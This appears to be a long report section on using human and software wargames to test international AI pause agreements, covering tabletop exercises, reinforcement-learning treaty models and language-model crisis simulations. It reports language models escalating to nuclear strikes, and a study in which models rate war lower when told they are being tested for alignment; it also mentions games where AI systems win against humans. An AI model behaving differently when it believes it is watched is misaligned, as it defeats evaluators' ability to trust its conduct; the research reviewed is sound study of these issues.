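The rest of the design depends on the question the game is meant to answer. "Would a pause work?" is too broad, because almost any ending could count as an answer. A better question is whether a guaranteed inspection would stop Washington from restarting if evidence of a breach appeared in the second year of a pause. The designer can then write down in advance which results would count against the guarantee.

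A game designed to teach a lesson may have that lesson built into its rules. Intelligence Rising is a tabletop exercise about a race to advanced AI, and its designers wanted to explore possible futures and raise awareness of catastrophic risks. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024; published in *Futures* in 2025), Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues explain that they designed the game so that companies race ahead unless governments regulate or plan early. Governments fall behind in most games, but partly because of this rule.

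The starting date determines which remedies are still possible. If play begins nine months before superintelligence, no team can have Plan A's monitoring technology in time, even by Alexander's estimate that it would take one to two years, and the designer may wrongly conclude that verification is hopeless. If play begins ten years before, the teams may sign readily because they don't yet have to give up much to comply. Playing the same agreement from two starting dates would show how much the result depends on the date.

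Each team's brief needs to include reasons both to keep the agreement and to break it. A Beijing team whose brief mentions only national greatness will probably cheat, and one whose brief mentions only the risk of human extinction will probably comply. The members of a team should also want different things. An American team might have a president facing an election, an intelligence chief who will take the blame for a missed breach, and a commerce secretary whose companies are losing money. A government can then break the agreement because of an internal quarrel, which can't happen when one player represents the whole state.

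The choice of players matters as much as the scenario they are given. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports six exercises in which players learned that China had launched a $200 billion programme to build AGI within 12 months. Players who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to counter Chinese progress or speed up America's. Those who stressed safety were willing to give up some of America's advantage to reach an understanding with China. All of them had received the same scenario, so a designer who invites mostly one sort of player largely determines the result.

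People who can play a foreign leadership convincingly are also hard to find. The National Security Institute's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) describes a game that tested whether an AI system could credibly imitate a state. NATO defence attachés took part in the game, which was held in November 2025 and involved an imaginary Arctic crisis.

The teams should get different information, and some of it should be wrong. If both teams can see each other's exact capabilities, neither has reason to fear a hidden project. If the evidence given to the Washington team is always true, its players will learn within a turn or two to trust every alarm. The designer must also decide whether players know when the game ends. A team that knows which turn is the last can cheat on it without fearing a response, so a breach on that turn is weak evidence against the agreement.

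Players need secret moves to cheat covertly, but the procedure for making those moves can encourage cheating. When a game of Intelligence Rising produces a treaty, the facilitator may ask each party privately whether it will comply or try to defect, and at least one usually defects. Players may take the question as a hint that a clever team ought to cheat. If every team handed in sealed orders every turn, whether or not a treaty existed, cheating would be one option among many. Hidden projects should also leave traces that the other side might find, since otherwise they will always benefit the team that runs them.

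Long turns can hide the delays that a test needs to measure. A turn of Intelligence Rising covers two years. Gan's follower can catch up in 12 months, so a breach, its discovery and the response would all fall within one turn, and the game could not show a response that came a month too late. Turns of four to six weeks would suit a test of the response window, and the adjudicator could skip quiet periods. Players who get only ten minutes in the room for a decision will also tend to choose the first option anyone suggests, and the designer may misread a rushed decision as hostility.

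The adjudicator decides whether an inspection finds anything and whether an attack works, so one person's opinion of arms control can determine the ending. In the discussion of *Thoughts on AI Safety Megagame Design*, a post about large live games, one player reported learning about as much from a 90-minute game as from an AI Futures Project wargame that lasted more than six hours. The player complained that in both games, what the game master had time to invent limited the results of creative moves. Designers can reduce this reliance on one person by writing the odds for foreseeable moves before play and letting experts with opposing views object to them. They can also have a separate panel, which wargamers call a white cell, rule on unforeseen moves instead of the person running the session.

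People tend to remember dramatic endings best, so it is important to keep records during play. The facilitators of Intelligence Rising filled in a report form for only 17 of the 43 games in the study. A notetaker at each table should write down every decision and the reasons players gave for it before they knew the outcome. Surveying players before and after a game would also show which views it changed. The Hoover Institution (2023) had players complete a survey on their phones before a US-China crisis game.

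A careless debrief can still distort the findings. Once players learn that a suspected site was innocent, those who demanded a strike may remember having had doubts. Before the adjudicator reveals the truth, each player should therefore write down privately what they believed, what they nearly did and what evidence would have changed their mind. The most senior person should speak last.

### A turn with ambiguous evidence

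The smelter case from the MIRI draft can be played as a turn. In month 14 of a pause, American analysts report that a Chinese aluminium smelter has drawn a lot of power for five months but shipped very little metal. Before play, the adjudicator secretly rolls a die to decide what is happening there. Washington gets the same report whatever the result.

| Die | The truth | Who in Beijing knows | What inspectors would find |
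|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A government project is training a model on hidden chips | The leader and the security minister | Chips, unless Beijing has ordered their removal, in which case a second roll decides |
| 2 | A company is doing so without permission | Nobody on the team | Chips and the company's records |
| 3–6 | The smelter is storing aluminium until prices rise | The trade minister | Aluminium, and a locked hall that belongs to the army |

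The turn takes an hour. The teams read their folders for ten minutes, talk among themselves for twenty and may then contact each other for fifteen. Each team then has five minutes to write sealed orders. Washington can ask for an explanation, request an inspection, publish its evidence, tell its companies to restart training, sabotage the site or wait. Beijing can open the site, refuse, ask for more time, move equipment or make its own accusation. The adjudicator reads both sets of orders together and spends the last ten minutes telling each team what it can now see.

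Just before writing orders, each American player privately records an estimate of the chance that the Chinese government is breaking the agreement. The designer knows the odds set by the die roll, but the players don't. There is a one in three chance that the smelter hides chips, and a one in six chance that it hides chips the government put there. If the American team assumes that the government is behind any hidden chips, it will be punishing Beijing for a company's actions half the time inspectors find them.

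Suppose the die shows 4, so Beijing is innocent, and Washington requests an inspection. Beijing's security minister wants a week to clear the army's hall, so the team asks for more time. A guilty government would ask for the same week to move its chips. If Washington restarts training at this point, the pause has collapsed because of a pile of aluminium, and the notes should record whether the players considered that Beijing might be innocent.

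Beijing could also use the MIRI draft's consensus rule to block the inspection. Half the pairs of teams could play under that rule and half under the alternative, in which a founding member's request is enough. If enough pairs played, each die result came up equally often in both groups, and Washington restarted much less under the alternative, drafters would have a reason to adopt it. The adjudicator would also count the weeks of game time before Washington did anything irreversible.

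### Intelligence Rising

Intelligence Rising grew out of an unstructured role-play that researchers from Oxford and Cambridge first tried in 2017. Gruetzemacher and colleagues draw on 43 games of the later, structured version, played from September 2020 to July 2024 and lasting almost 200 hours in total. Most games had 8 to 12 players.

Two teams play the American and Chinese governments, and two play technology companies, such as Alphabet and Tencent. Each turn, a team chooses two policy actions and describes them in its own words. These might be anything from a naval blockade to a scholarship scheme. The team also divides its research effort among projects on a "technology tree", a chart that shows which advances depend on which. All teams commit to their choices before learning what the others have done, and the facilitator then works out the results. Dice rolls and scores for military,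 cyber and "soft" power help decide whether an action succeeds. Radically transformative AI, which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did, is at the top of the tree. A team that deploys it rolls dice for safety, and a single bad roll means a bad ending for every team.

Companies almost always raced when research was public. They spent much of their time telling governments how important safety was, but put most of their effort into capabilities until the game was nearly over. In almost every game, the facilitator explicitly offered the team about to deploy the most advanced AI a chance to wait because of safety concerns. No team took it, although many players knew the risks well. Games often ended better when players paused earlier, before anyone had reached that level.

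This difference matters for the timing of a pause. The MIRI draft would stop development well before the last step, but Plan A's long pause would begin close to the point where no team in these games chose to wait. The game's structure may partly explain why none did, since teams often reached that point on the final turn and had no later turn in which to benefit from waiting.

Losing a race could be dangerous too. In quite a few games, the runners-up attacked the leader to prevent it from deploying its AI, and players in a few games used nuclear weapons. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reports that the developers have become more concerned about governments using force this way. They now also think a deal must guarantee each side's political independence after somebody builds such AI, because a state that expects to lose its independence will see the leader's success as a threat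 to its existence. Counting chips and inspecting training runs don't provide that guarantee, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that it would be hard to stop the winner from breaking its word.

Players agreed to slow down or to develop AI jointly in only a few games, and they often defected. Negotiations that began under time pressure near the end usually failed, and agreements signed in haste often collapsed in cyber or military conflict during the closing minutes. Players had the best prospects when they recognised the problem early, built trust over years and then signed treaties with rigorous verification. Even then, a dice roll typically decided whether the AI was safe.

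The games are stronger evidence for negotiating early than for any particular form of verification. Facilitators made cheating harder when the parties had put more effort into verification, so its value was built into the rules. But the players themselves chose to put off negotiating until the end, and they rarely made audits of companies a priority.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in their study. The three facilitators had helped design the game. They also supplied the observations and wrote the study with the colleague who led the review. Most players were young, well educated and fairly affluent people from Europe and North America. Five of the games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, whose members tend to be unusually concerned about AI. The game also gives start-ups no role in the main story, although they have led much of the real innovation.

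These weaknesses especially affect what the games suggest about the two governments. Players portrayed China as steadier than the United States and at least as careful about safety. They also made agreements much less reliable whenever a Republican president succeeded a Democrat. But many players were less comfortable in Chinese roles than in Western ones, and even Americans found it hard to switch quickly between playing presidents of different parties. The results may therefore reflect what these players thought of the two governments and the two parties. A later game could check this by giving the same roles to former officials from both countries and both parties.

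### Two AI Futures Project games

The AI Futures Project runs its own tabletop games. Someone who played in two of them has published an account that doesn't identify the other players. The two games ended in opposite ways.

The first game resembled Plan A. The American leadership was more worried about AI and more competent than the participant expects it to be in reality, and it led an international agreement to pause for as long as possible. The pause held, and the humans won easily. In the second game, China had the worried and competent leaders, who considered both human extinction and American dominance unacceptable. Companies, Europe and the other parties behaved roughly as their players expect them to in reality, and one player played the AI systems. China couldn't bring about a pause, and the AI systems won easily.

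The participant's explanation is that China had much less leverage, because the United States had more computing power and more influence abroad. The difference was clearest in each side's fallback, meaning what it would get without an agreement (negotiators call the best such option a BATNA, or "best alternative to a negotiated agreement"). In the first game, America's fallback was more or less to win the race and accept some risk of an AI takeover. China's was to lose the race, so it would take almost any deal that gave it a share in the future.

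Suppose, for example, that a race has a 70 per cent chance of leaving America in control, a 10 per cent chance of leaving China in control and a 20 per cent chance of an AI takeover. If full control is worth 100 to either country and any other outcome is worth nothing, racing is worth 70 to America and 10 to China. An agreement that cut the chance of a takeover to 5 per cent would leave 95 to divide, 15 more than the combined value of racing. Any deal that gave China between 10 and 25 would benefit both countries.

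Now suppose the American leaders don't believe in the danger, and think they have a 90 per cent chance of winning the race and China has the other 10 per cent. They will reject any deal that gives them less than 90 per cent of the control, which leaves China at most 10 per cent. Because China still sees a 5 per cent chance of a takeover under the deal, it values this share at 9.5 at most, which is less than its fallback of 10. No division suits both sides, and China has too little to give up to solve this by being more generous.

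The second game seems to have gone much like this. According to the participant, even if China was ahead in safety and put all its resources into closing the gap in computing power, it could still have nothing to offer a United States that was in the lead and didn't care about the risk of a takeover.

In the first game, third countries reduced China's leverage. China made a counterproposal to the American deal, but even economic partners such as Brazil wouldn't support it because they were afraid to oppose the United States. A future game could include countries that control part of the chip supply, such as Taiwan and the Netherlands, where the most advanced chip-printing machines come from. They could threaten to withhold supplies, which would change America's options if there were no deal, whereas Brazil could mostly offer diplomatic support.

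The late start also limited China's options, because the second game began about nine months before superintelligence. If China had needed three months to persuade Washington to accept the MIRI draft, the 120 days for registering chips would have run until about month seven. The parties would then have had roughly two months to find out whether the registers were accurate. China would also have had little time to build the data centres it needed to catch up.

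Kokotajlo thinks China could have played more boldly, and a replay in which it pressed for a deal from the first turn would test that. In the invented example, boldness helps if it worsens the American fallback. If China could credibly threaten sabotage that lowered America's fallback from 90 to 75, while China's stayed at 10, a deal that gave China a fifth of the control would then suit both sides. But the same threat might lead Washington to attack first.

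During the second game, conventional missile strikes destroyed data centres that held much of the world's computing power. Taiwan then became even more important, because a month of its chip production was now a larger share of the total. This complicates Plan A's idea that destroying new data centres would return both sides to where they started. Even if the strikes left the two sides level, the one with better access to new chips would recover sooner and might be far ahead a year later.

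The two results don't show that a Chinese proposal must fail, because American refusal was largely part of the set-up. The organisers gave the strongest party a willing leadership in one game and an indifferent one in the other. The players discovered how little a committed and competent China could do about that refusal, at least when it started late. A third game could begin several years earlier, with a worried China and an American cabinet divided over the danger.

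### The RAND and Canadian exercises

RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* reports that the organisation's AGI centre has run hundreds of simulations. In a typical one, a group of officials or experts advises the American president during an AI crisis, with no agreement in force. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of one scenario over two months, beginning in spring 2025. The 50 participants played the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the president on security. Seventeen were current or former American officials, and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere.

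Each run lasted two hours and had two turns. In the first, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and utilities has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is behind it. In the second, set a week later, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack and are now spreading through computer systems around the world.

The players' recommendations in the first turn depended on whom they blamed for the attack. If China was responsible, they considered it an act of war and wanted to pre-empt Chinese moves elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that ideally included China. If it was a rogue AI, they wanted to cooperate rapidly with China to lock down networks. The United States could hardly mobilise against China while working closely with it, so the players looked for steps that made sense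 whoever was responsible. They suggested strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure, isolating data centres that the attack might have compromised and planning how to disable dangerous robots.

In the second turn, all four groups considered international cooperation, including with China, vital. They wanted a back channel to Beijing for this kind of emergency, and the two governments would have to set it up beforehand.

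An agreement could adopt both ideas. After a serious alarm, the parties could isolate the suspect hardware and talk through a prearranged channel before either had to name a culprit. The incident channel that the White House announced in September 2026 might serve this purpose if the two governments also used it for suspected breaches. But isolation would have to be reversible and cause little disruption, or a party could raise alarms just to interrupt its rival's work.

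The exercises can't show whether Beijing would cooperate, because nobody played the Chinese government. Notetakers listened for the questions that troubled players and for the capabilities and plans they wanted, so the report consists largely of things the government should learn or acquire. To test an agreement, someone would need to note each time a player consulted the text, ignored it or couldn't tell what it required. Smith and colleagues suggest that future players might have the means to trace an attack quickly. A test of an agreement could usefully compare groups that could do this alone with groups that had to do it jointly with Chinese investigators.

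The exercises that Predd and colleagues report come closer to the decision to sign. In their second turn, a leading American company claims to have reached AGI and asks the government for support. Players who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted more aggressive action, even if it meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. Players' definitions of "AGI" also affected how much time they thought they had. Two governments with different definitions could therefore disagree about whether there was still time for a deal, even if they saw the same test results. An early agreement on how to measure capabilities might be worth having even if it set no limits.

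Cass-Beggs and da Mota, in *AI National Security Scenarios*, describe a day-long workshop in Ottawa on 26 March 2025. The hosts were the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, and the Privy Council Office, which supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet. About 30 security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and industry representatives considered five possible worlds in 2030:

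- AI has stalled at about its present level.
- AI is more advanced and mostly under its users' control, but society has become dangerously dependent on it.
- Two or more actors have superintelligence that they can control.
- One actor has it.
- Nobody can control it.

The participants discussed these worlds without making moves against one another, so the workshop produced recommendations but no record of decisions under pressure. Their advice included preventing anyone from developing AGI or superintelligence until a legitimate process had found the risk tolerable. They also suggested that rival powers consider protocols for predictable sabotage and retaliation, to reduce the risk of sudden escalation. If the leading powers refuse to cooperate, Cass-Beggs and da Mota want other governments to lay the foundations of an agreement that those powers could join later.

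That last proposal is worth testing in its own game. Brazil's behaviour in the AI Futures Project's first game suggests that smaller countries might abandon such an agreement as soon as Washington objected. But Brazil's players had to choose between a Chinese proposal and an American one. Smaller countries might find it easier to defend a text that Canada and others had drafted before any crisis. Checking the text against the five worlds would also be useful, because an agreement that keeps two cautious rivals level could be worthless once one actor has superintelligence and no longer needs anyone's consent.

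Few published games have directly tested a pause or a compute limit, and those published in 2026 have mostly dealt with other questions. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) applies RAND's format to a biological crisis and proposes capabilities including better disease surveillance and early warning. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet members in an AI-enabled crisis. The AI Futures Project's games come closest to a direct test, but the account above comes from a single player.

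RAND's two-hour format would be easy to adapt. The first turn could open with the report about the smelter instead of a cyberattack. A second group could play Beijing in another room, and both groups would have the text of the agreement.

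## Running the agreement many times with software players

A game with human players follows one path through an agreement. If Washington restarts training because of the smelter, the designer can't return the same players to month 14 with no memory of what happened and see what they would have done had Beijing opened the site a day sooner. With software players, the designer can save the game just before a branch point, force the move that the players didn't make, and continue from there.

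Software players are also fast. Seven two-way branch points produce 128 possible histories, and playing each one 20 times would take 2,560 games. The 43 games of Intelligence Rising that Gruetzemacher's team studied took almost four years, and at that pace 2,560 would take more than two centuries. League and Dawson expect AI players to complete hundreds of runs in hours. The usefulness of those runs depends on how the software chooses its moves.

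### Players that follow fixed rules

The simplest software player follows a rule that the designer writes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each inspection has a 1 per cent chance of wrongly accusing an honest host, and that a party leaves the agreement after its first wrongful accusation. With four inspections a year, an honest party has a 33 per cent chance of leaving within ten years. With 20 a year, the MIRI draft's limit, the chance is 87 per cent. If the party leaves only after two wrongful accusations in the same year, the chance falls to 0.6 per cent with four inspections a year and 16 per cent with 20.

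A patient party facing 20 inspections a year is therefore less likely to leave than an impatient one facing four. This example ignores the cheating that more inspections would deter. The party's patience matters more here than the clause does, but the designer made up how patient the party is. Rules like these are easy to check and show which assumption a result depends on most. They can't show how a government would behave, and a player that follows them will never do anything unexpected.

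### Players that learn: the climate precedent

In reinforcement learning, the designer specifies each player's rewards and possible moves, and the software learns by trial and error which moves earn the highest reward. Climate researchers already use this method to compare treaty designs. *AI for Global Climate Cooperation* (Zhang, Williams et al., 2022) introduced RICE-N, a simulation of the world's economy and climate in which each region is a separate learning agent. In each step, typically five years, the regions negotiate and then set their savings, emission cuts, trade and tariffs. The model then calculates the effects on output and temperature. Because negotiation is a separate component, a researcher can swap one treaty for another without changing how the model simulates the economy and climate. The regions are fictitious, though Zhang and colleagues fitted the model's parameters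 to real data.

RICE-N can model a promise in two ways. It can remove the forbidden moves, so a region that has promised a 20 per cent cut cannot cut less. Or it can leave every region free to cheat and let the others see the breach and learn to punish it. Zhang and colleagues consider the second way more realistic, since no world authority enforces treaties. A test of an AI agreement would also need the second way, because a simulation in which nobody can cheat cannot test verification.

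*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) summarises a comparison of two treaty designs in RICE-N. In the first, regions bargain in pairs, and each states the emissions cut it promises and the cut it wants in return. In the second, a club of regions adopts a common minimum cut and charges tariffs on outsiders according to how far they fall short. The two designs led to materially different climate and economic results in the same economy, and the club sustained itself in the configurations the researchers tested. The MIRI draft's export controls on holdout states work on a similar principle, so it would be worth running a version of this comparison for AI.

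In a more recent experiment, Moll-Elsborg, Lassen and Pereira (2026, *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Global Climate Policy Cooperation*) trained four identical countries over 70 simulated years. Every year, the countries propose commitments to one another, accept or reject them, and then choose how much to cut emissions. The researchers varied only the penalty for breaking an accepted commitment. The last column adds up the four countries' costs from climate damage and policy, so figures closer to zero are better.

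| Penalty | Commitments broken | Highest average commitment any country accepted (0 to 1) | Combined result, worst to best of three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Not applicable | Not applicable | −89.50 to −88.15 |
| Low | 5 to 15 of 69 | 0.68 | −85.86 to −85.10 |
| Medium | None | 0.83 | −85.57 to −85.25 |
| High | None | 0.32 | −88.53 to −85.71 |

Without a penalty, each country left the work to the others. A medium penalty ended the cheating. With a high penalty, the countries avoided ambitious commitments, presumably because the punishment for a slip would have been too severe. If governments reacted the same way, Plan A's threat to their data centres might lead them to accept only ceilings they were sure they could stay under. The evidence for this effect is thin, though. Each row is based on three runs, the best run with the high penalty came close to those with the medium one,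 and peak warming was about the same under all three penalties. Moll-Elsborg and colleagues call their work a proof of concept that supports statements about mechanisms but not predictions about countries.

The behavior of trained agents also depends on choices that have nothing to do with the treaty. *Crafting Desirable Climate Trajectories with RL Explored Socio-Environmental Simulations* (2024) acknowledges that its choice of learning algorithm and parameters was arbitrary and directly affects the outcomes. Heitzig, Oechssler and colleagues (2023), in *Improving International Climate Policy via Mutually Conditional Binding Commitments*, want RICE-N to include social factors and groups other than states. An AI version would have a more basic problem, because no science connects a training run to the chance of catastrophe the way climate science connects emissions to temperature. The designer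 would therefore have to invent the rewards, as Gan did. Trained agents also learn how to live with a treaty by replaying it many times, which a government that signs it once cannot do.

### A run with language models, step by step

A language model can work from the agreement and a brief written in prose, so its aims don't need to be expressed as numbers. It can also answer in prose and propose a move that nobody programmed. The table shows how a designer could set up the smelter case.

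| Part of the run | What the designer supplies | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Role brief | A country, its aims and the text of the agreement | A brief that tells the model to win |
| Private information | Washington gets the smelter's power data; Beijing learns the truth only if someone in its government would know it | Facts that leak from one brief into another |
| Memory | A record of earlier turns, which the software adds to each new request | Errors that build up as the record grows |
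| Permitted moves | A fixed menu, or any move in the player's own words | A menu without conditional offers |
| Adjudicator | Written odds and a recorded die roll | A model that makes rulings without fixed odds |
| Transcript | Messages, sealed orders and stated reasons, saved separately | Reasons that don't fit the orders |
| Scoring | Whether anyone restarted training, after how many weeks, and whether Beijing was guilty | Measures chosen after seeing the results |

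The crisis simulation in *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, King's College London, 2026) offers a good pattern for a single turn. Each model first assesses the situation and predicts its opponent's next move. Both models then simultaneously choose a public signal and a private action, which needn't match. Comparing signals with actions gives a measure of bluffing. The software also occasionally replaces a chosen action with a more aggressive one, and only the side whose action was replaced knows it was an accident. In a simulation of an AI agreement, the accident could be a company training a model without its government's permission.

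If a model also adjudicates the game, its rulings add noise. For the preprint *Thumb on the scale*, Epstein (2026) had AI judges rule twice on the same 378 moves with the same die rolls. On the second pass, 3 to 6 per cent of outcomes changed when the judges could only adjust odds from a rulebook, compared with 14 to 16 per cent when they set the odds freely. The written odds recommended for human games are therefore just as useful when a model adjudicates.

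To test a clause, the designer changes it and nothing else. For example, half the runs could allow 20 challenge inspections a year and half could allow four, with the same briefs, menu and odds. Each run with 20 inspections would be paired with a run with four, and both would use the same die roll, so that a smelter that is innocent in one is innocent in the other. The designer should also use one fixed version of the model throughout, since developers sometimes update hosted models without notice. It also helps to add a third set of runs that changes something irrelevant, such as the smelter's name. If the name affects the result as much as the number of inspections does, the designer can't learn anything about inspections from the experiment.

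*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) uses this method in a very simple game. Each turn, every player either attacks or does nothing, and the game ends as soon as anyone attacks. Having several powers instead of two raised the chance of war by 16.3 percentage points, and announcing when the game would end also raised it. *The Shibboleth Effect* (2026) keeps the players' goals and instructions fixed and changes only the language of the simulation, from English to Turkish. But it does not rotate the models through the roles, so the effect of the language is hard to separate from the effect of which model played which role. In a test of an AI agreement, every model should play both Beijing and Washington.

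### Software and people in the same game

In-Q-Tel, a non-profit company that invests in technology for American intelligence agencies, built Snow Globe, a platform for wargames in which players can make any move they can describe. Language models can act as allies, opponents, advisers or adjudicators, write new events, or play the whole game without people. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (Brennan, Grunspan and colleagues, 2025) describes a game that In-Q-Tel and the CIA jointly designed and ran in April 2025. Six people used AI assistants to develop a strategy for a geopolitical crisis. They chose among six personalities for the assistants, including a Pacifist that preferred the least aggressive option and an Aggressor that preferred the most aggressive.

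Three-quarters of survey respondents said their assistant had suggested a course of action they hadn't considered. That probably means three people out of four, since three-quarters of six isn't a whole number. All the respondents agreed that the assistant "seemed accurate", which measures their impression rather than its accuracy. The game tested how intelligence officers might work with AI, so it gives no direct evidence about how well a model can play a state.

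The preparations are more instructive for treaty testing. In an earlier trial, Brennan and colleagues tailored the assistants' personalities to each participant and were surprised at how similarly the assistants behaved. The small model, Mistral 7B, also tended to favour diplomatic negotiation even when this contradicted its assigned personality. The larger GPT-3.5 did so less. An agreement tested with such players could look very stable only because those assigned to be hawks in both cabinets kept proposing talks.

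In the Arctic game at George Mason University's National Security Institute, ChatGPT 4.0 played Russia against fifteen defence attachés and other military representatives from 12 NATO countries. The crisis began when Russia anchored a drilling platform in Norwegian waters near Svalbard under naval escort. The model's instructions gave weights to Russian priorities and institutions, penalised options that risked escalation, and required a single national decision each turn.

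The attachés and four outside experts on Russia found much of the play convincing. When Norway tried to board the platform, the model sent armed coast guard vessels, protested to the UN Security Council, banned exports of Arctic crude and staged footage that made the boarding look like aggression. The allies then disagreed about whether to press on or hold back. A designer testing an AI agreement would want an opponent that can divide allies in this way, because the agreement would also depend on allies agreeing about what they had seen.

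But the simulated Russia was too reasonable. It never made a nuclear threat, took disproportionate action or tried a personal back channel between leaders. The National Security Institute traces this partly to its own instructions, which rewarded caution and described Russia's institutions in more detail than its leader's temperament. The model also got facts wrong. It offered Poland better terms on Russian liquefied natural gas, which Russia doesn't sell there, and it justified a "Scientific Safety Zone" by citing a maritime safety convention that doesn't provide for one. The model's explanations covered what each move would achieve but not why it had rejected the alternatives.

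Some participants also thought that the pressure continued whatever NATO did. Such unresponsiveness would matter most in a test of a treaty clause. If a simulated Beijing behaves the same way whether inspectors can come four times a year or 20, inspection frequency will appear to have no effect, and the designer may wrongly conclude that the clause doesn't work.

### Frontier models in simulated crises

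In 2024, researchers began reporting systematic tests of language models in simulated military crises. Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, play the leaders of imaginary nations. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that all five escalated, and that most of them occasionally chose violent or even nuclear action. Also in 2024, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. According to Payne, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and very sensitive to how the scenario was presented. The models in these studies are now several generations old, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

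Newer models can still be very aggressive. Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play 21 nuclear crises against one another and against copies of themselves, for 329 turns in total. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games, and 76 per cent reached threats of strategic nuclear attack. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases GPT-5.2 made an already extreme choice and the software added an accident that led to all-out war. The models could also choose from eight concessions, ranging from a minimal one to complete surrender, but none ever did.

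GPT-5.2's behaviour depended heavily on whether the scenario had a deadline. It lost all four of its games against the other models when there was no deadline, and its median peak escalation was equivalent to nuclear posturing. When there was a deadline, it won six games out of eight, and the median rose above the level of a strategic nuclear threat. Payne notes that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so something else in those scenarios may have contributed. If the effect is real, it would complicate using models to test Finke's five-year agreement, because they might treat the expiry date as the time to attack.

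The results are quite different when models answer one question at a time. For *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) collected about 380,000 answers from eight models, including GPT-5.2. Depending on the model, 8 to 23 per cent of answers to the crisis questions recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use, but no model recommended use more than 1.9 per cent of the time. A player with a 1.9 per cent chance of using nuclear weapons each turn would use them at some point in about 26 per cent of games of the average length of Payne's games. GPT-5.2 used them in 64 per cent of its games there, so the format of the test must account for much of the difference.

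League and Dawson suspect the cause is the goal given to the players. They ran a crisis between two nuclear-armed states with a long border dispute and let the models set their own aims. The states found ways out, even after one of them received new tactical nuclear weapons. When League and Dawson instead told that state to settle the dispute on its own terms, nuclear weapons were soon used. They ran each version only a few times, and their players could write their own moves, whereas Payne's chose from a menu. They propose a few hundred runs with a single model to separate the effect of the goal from that of the menu. Anyone who tests an AI agreement should run the same kind of check before drawing conclusions, because instructing the Beijing player to "win the AI race" may determine the outcome before the first inspection.

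Jensen and colleagues also asked the models whether a state should cooperate with an arms control agreement to limit nuclear weapons or their spread. GLM, a Chinese model, declined in 72 per cent of answers and Gemini in 69 per cent, while ERNIE, another Chinese model, cooperated in 59 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 56 per cent. A designer could therefore make an agreement look twice as attractive by choosing a different model to play one of the parties.

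### Whether models can stand in for governments

The wording of a question and the order of its options can influence a model's answer in ways that would be unusual among government ministers. On the arms-control questions, Jensen and colleagues presented the two options in random order, so each position should have been chosen about half the time. Meta's Llama picked the second option in 65 per cent of its answers. For the crisis questions, they tested the effect of adding two sentences, one saying that the state's survival was at stake and the other raising the possibility of a strategic nuclear strike. This increased nuclear recommendations by 8.3 percentage points for the Chinese model DeepSeek but had no significant effect on most of the others. The choice of country mattered more. Averaged across models, the nuclear options accounted for 31 per cent of answers when the state was North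 Korea and 10 per cent when it was the United States. Some of this gap may reflect real differences in doctrine, but the benchmark can't measure how much.

A fixed list of options can also keep a model from giving the answer it otherwise would. When Jensen and colleagues let models reject the listed options, the models did so in 14 of 24 arms-control answers, and all 14 proposed conditional cooperation. Most of the bargaining over an AI agreement would be about such conditions, so a test that offered only "comply" and "cheat" would miss much of what it is meant to examine.

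One model's answers vary between runs. All five repetitions of a question agreed for only 65 per cent of arms-control questions and 43 per cent of crisis questions. But the answers vary around tendencies that every copy of the model shares, so repeated runs can't stand in for many governments. League and Dawson compare this to weighing a steak with the butcher's thumb on the scale, where a hundred weighings give a very precise but wrong answer. Using several models helps reveal such a bias, although models trained on much the same text may well share some biases.

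The models' training text includes the theory that a wargame is supposed to test. Payne's models wrote about escalation ladders, credibility and closing windows of opportunity without being told to, and one deliberately built a reputation for irrationality, a tactic Schelling had described decades earlier. This may be good strategic reasoning or a good imitation of books about strategy. League and Dawson ran a set of Napoleonic games in which France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever else was happening in the simulated world.

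*Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) reports 3,604 simulated games about a dispute over Greenland. It rightly concludes that the results reflect what the training data suggests about how leaders are expected to behave, not the psychology of any real president. Models whose training data includes the MIRI draft or Plan A could similarly repeat the expectations in those documents about how the parties would act. A designer can check for this by changing the names, the technology and the order of events, and seeing whether the players still follow the published story.

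Models may also behave differently when they know they are being tested. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, to play a leader and rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. The forecasts they received varied in five respects, such as the chance of success and the number of civilian victims. The average rating was 20.7, but it fell to 7.3 when Chupilkin added the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values". Every model's average fell.

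The sentence also changed which forecast influenced the models most. The chance of success had the largest influence on 17 of the 20 models without the sentence, while civilian victims had the largest influence on 12 with it. A designer therefore can't correct for the models' more peaceful behaviour by adjusting the results by a constant amount. The experiment doesn't show how often models recognise a test without being told, but it is reason enough to keep phrases such as "safety evaluation" out of the briefs, except in some games run for comparison to measure their effect.

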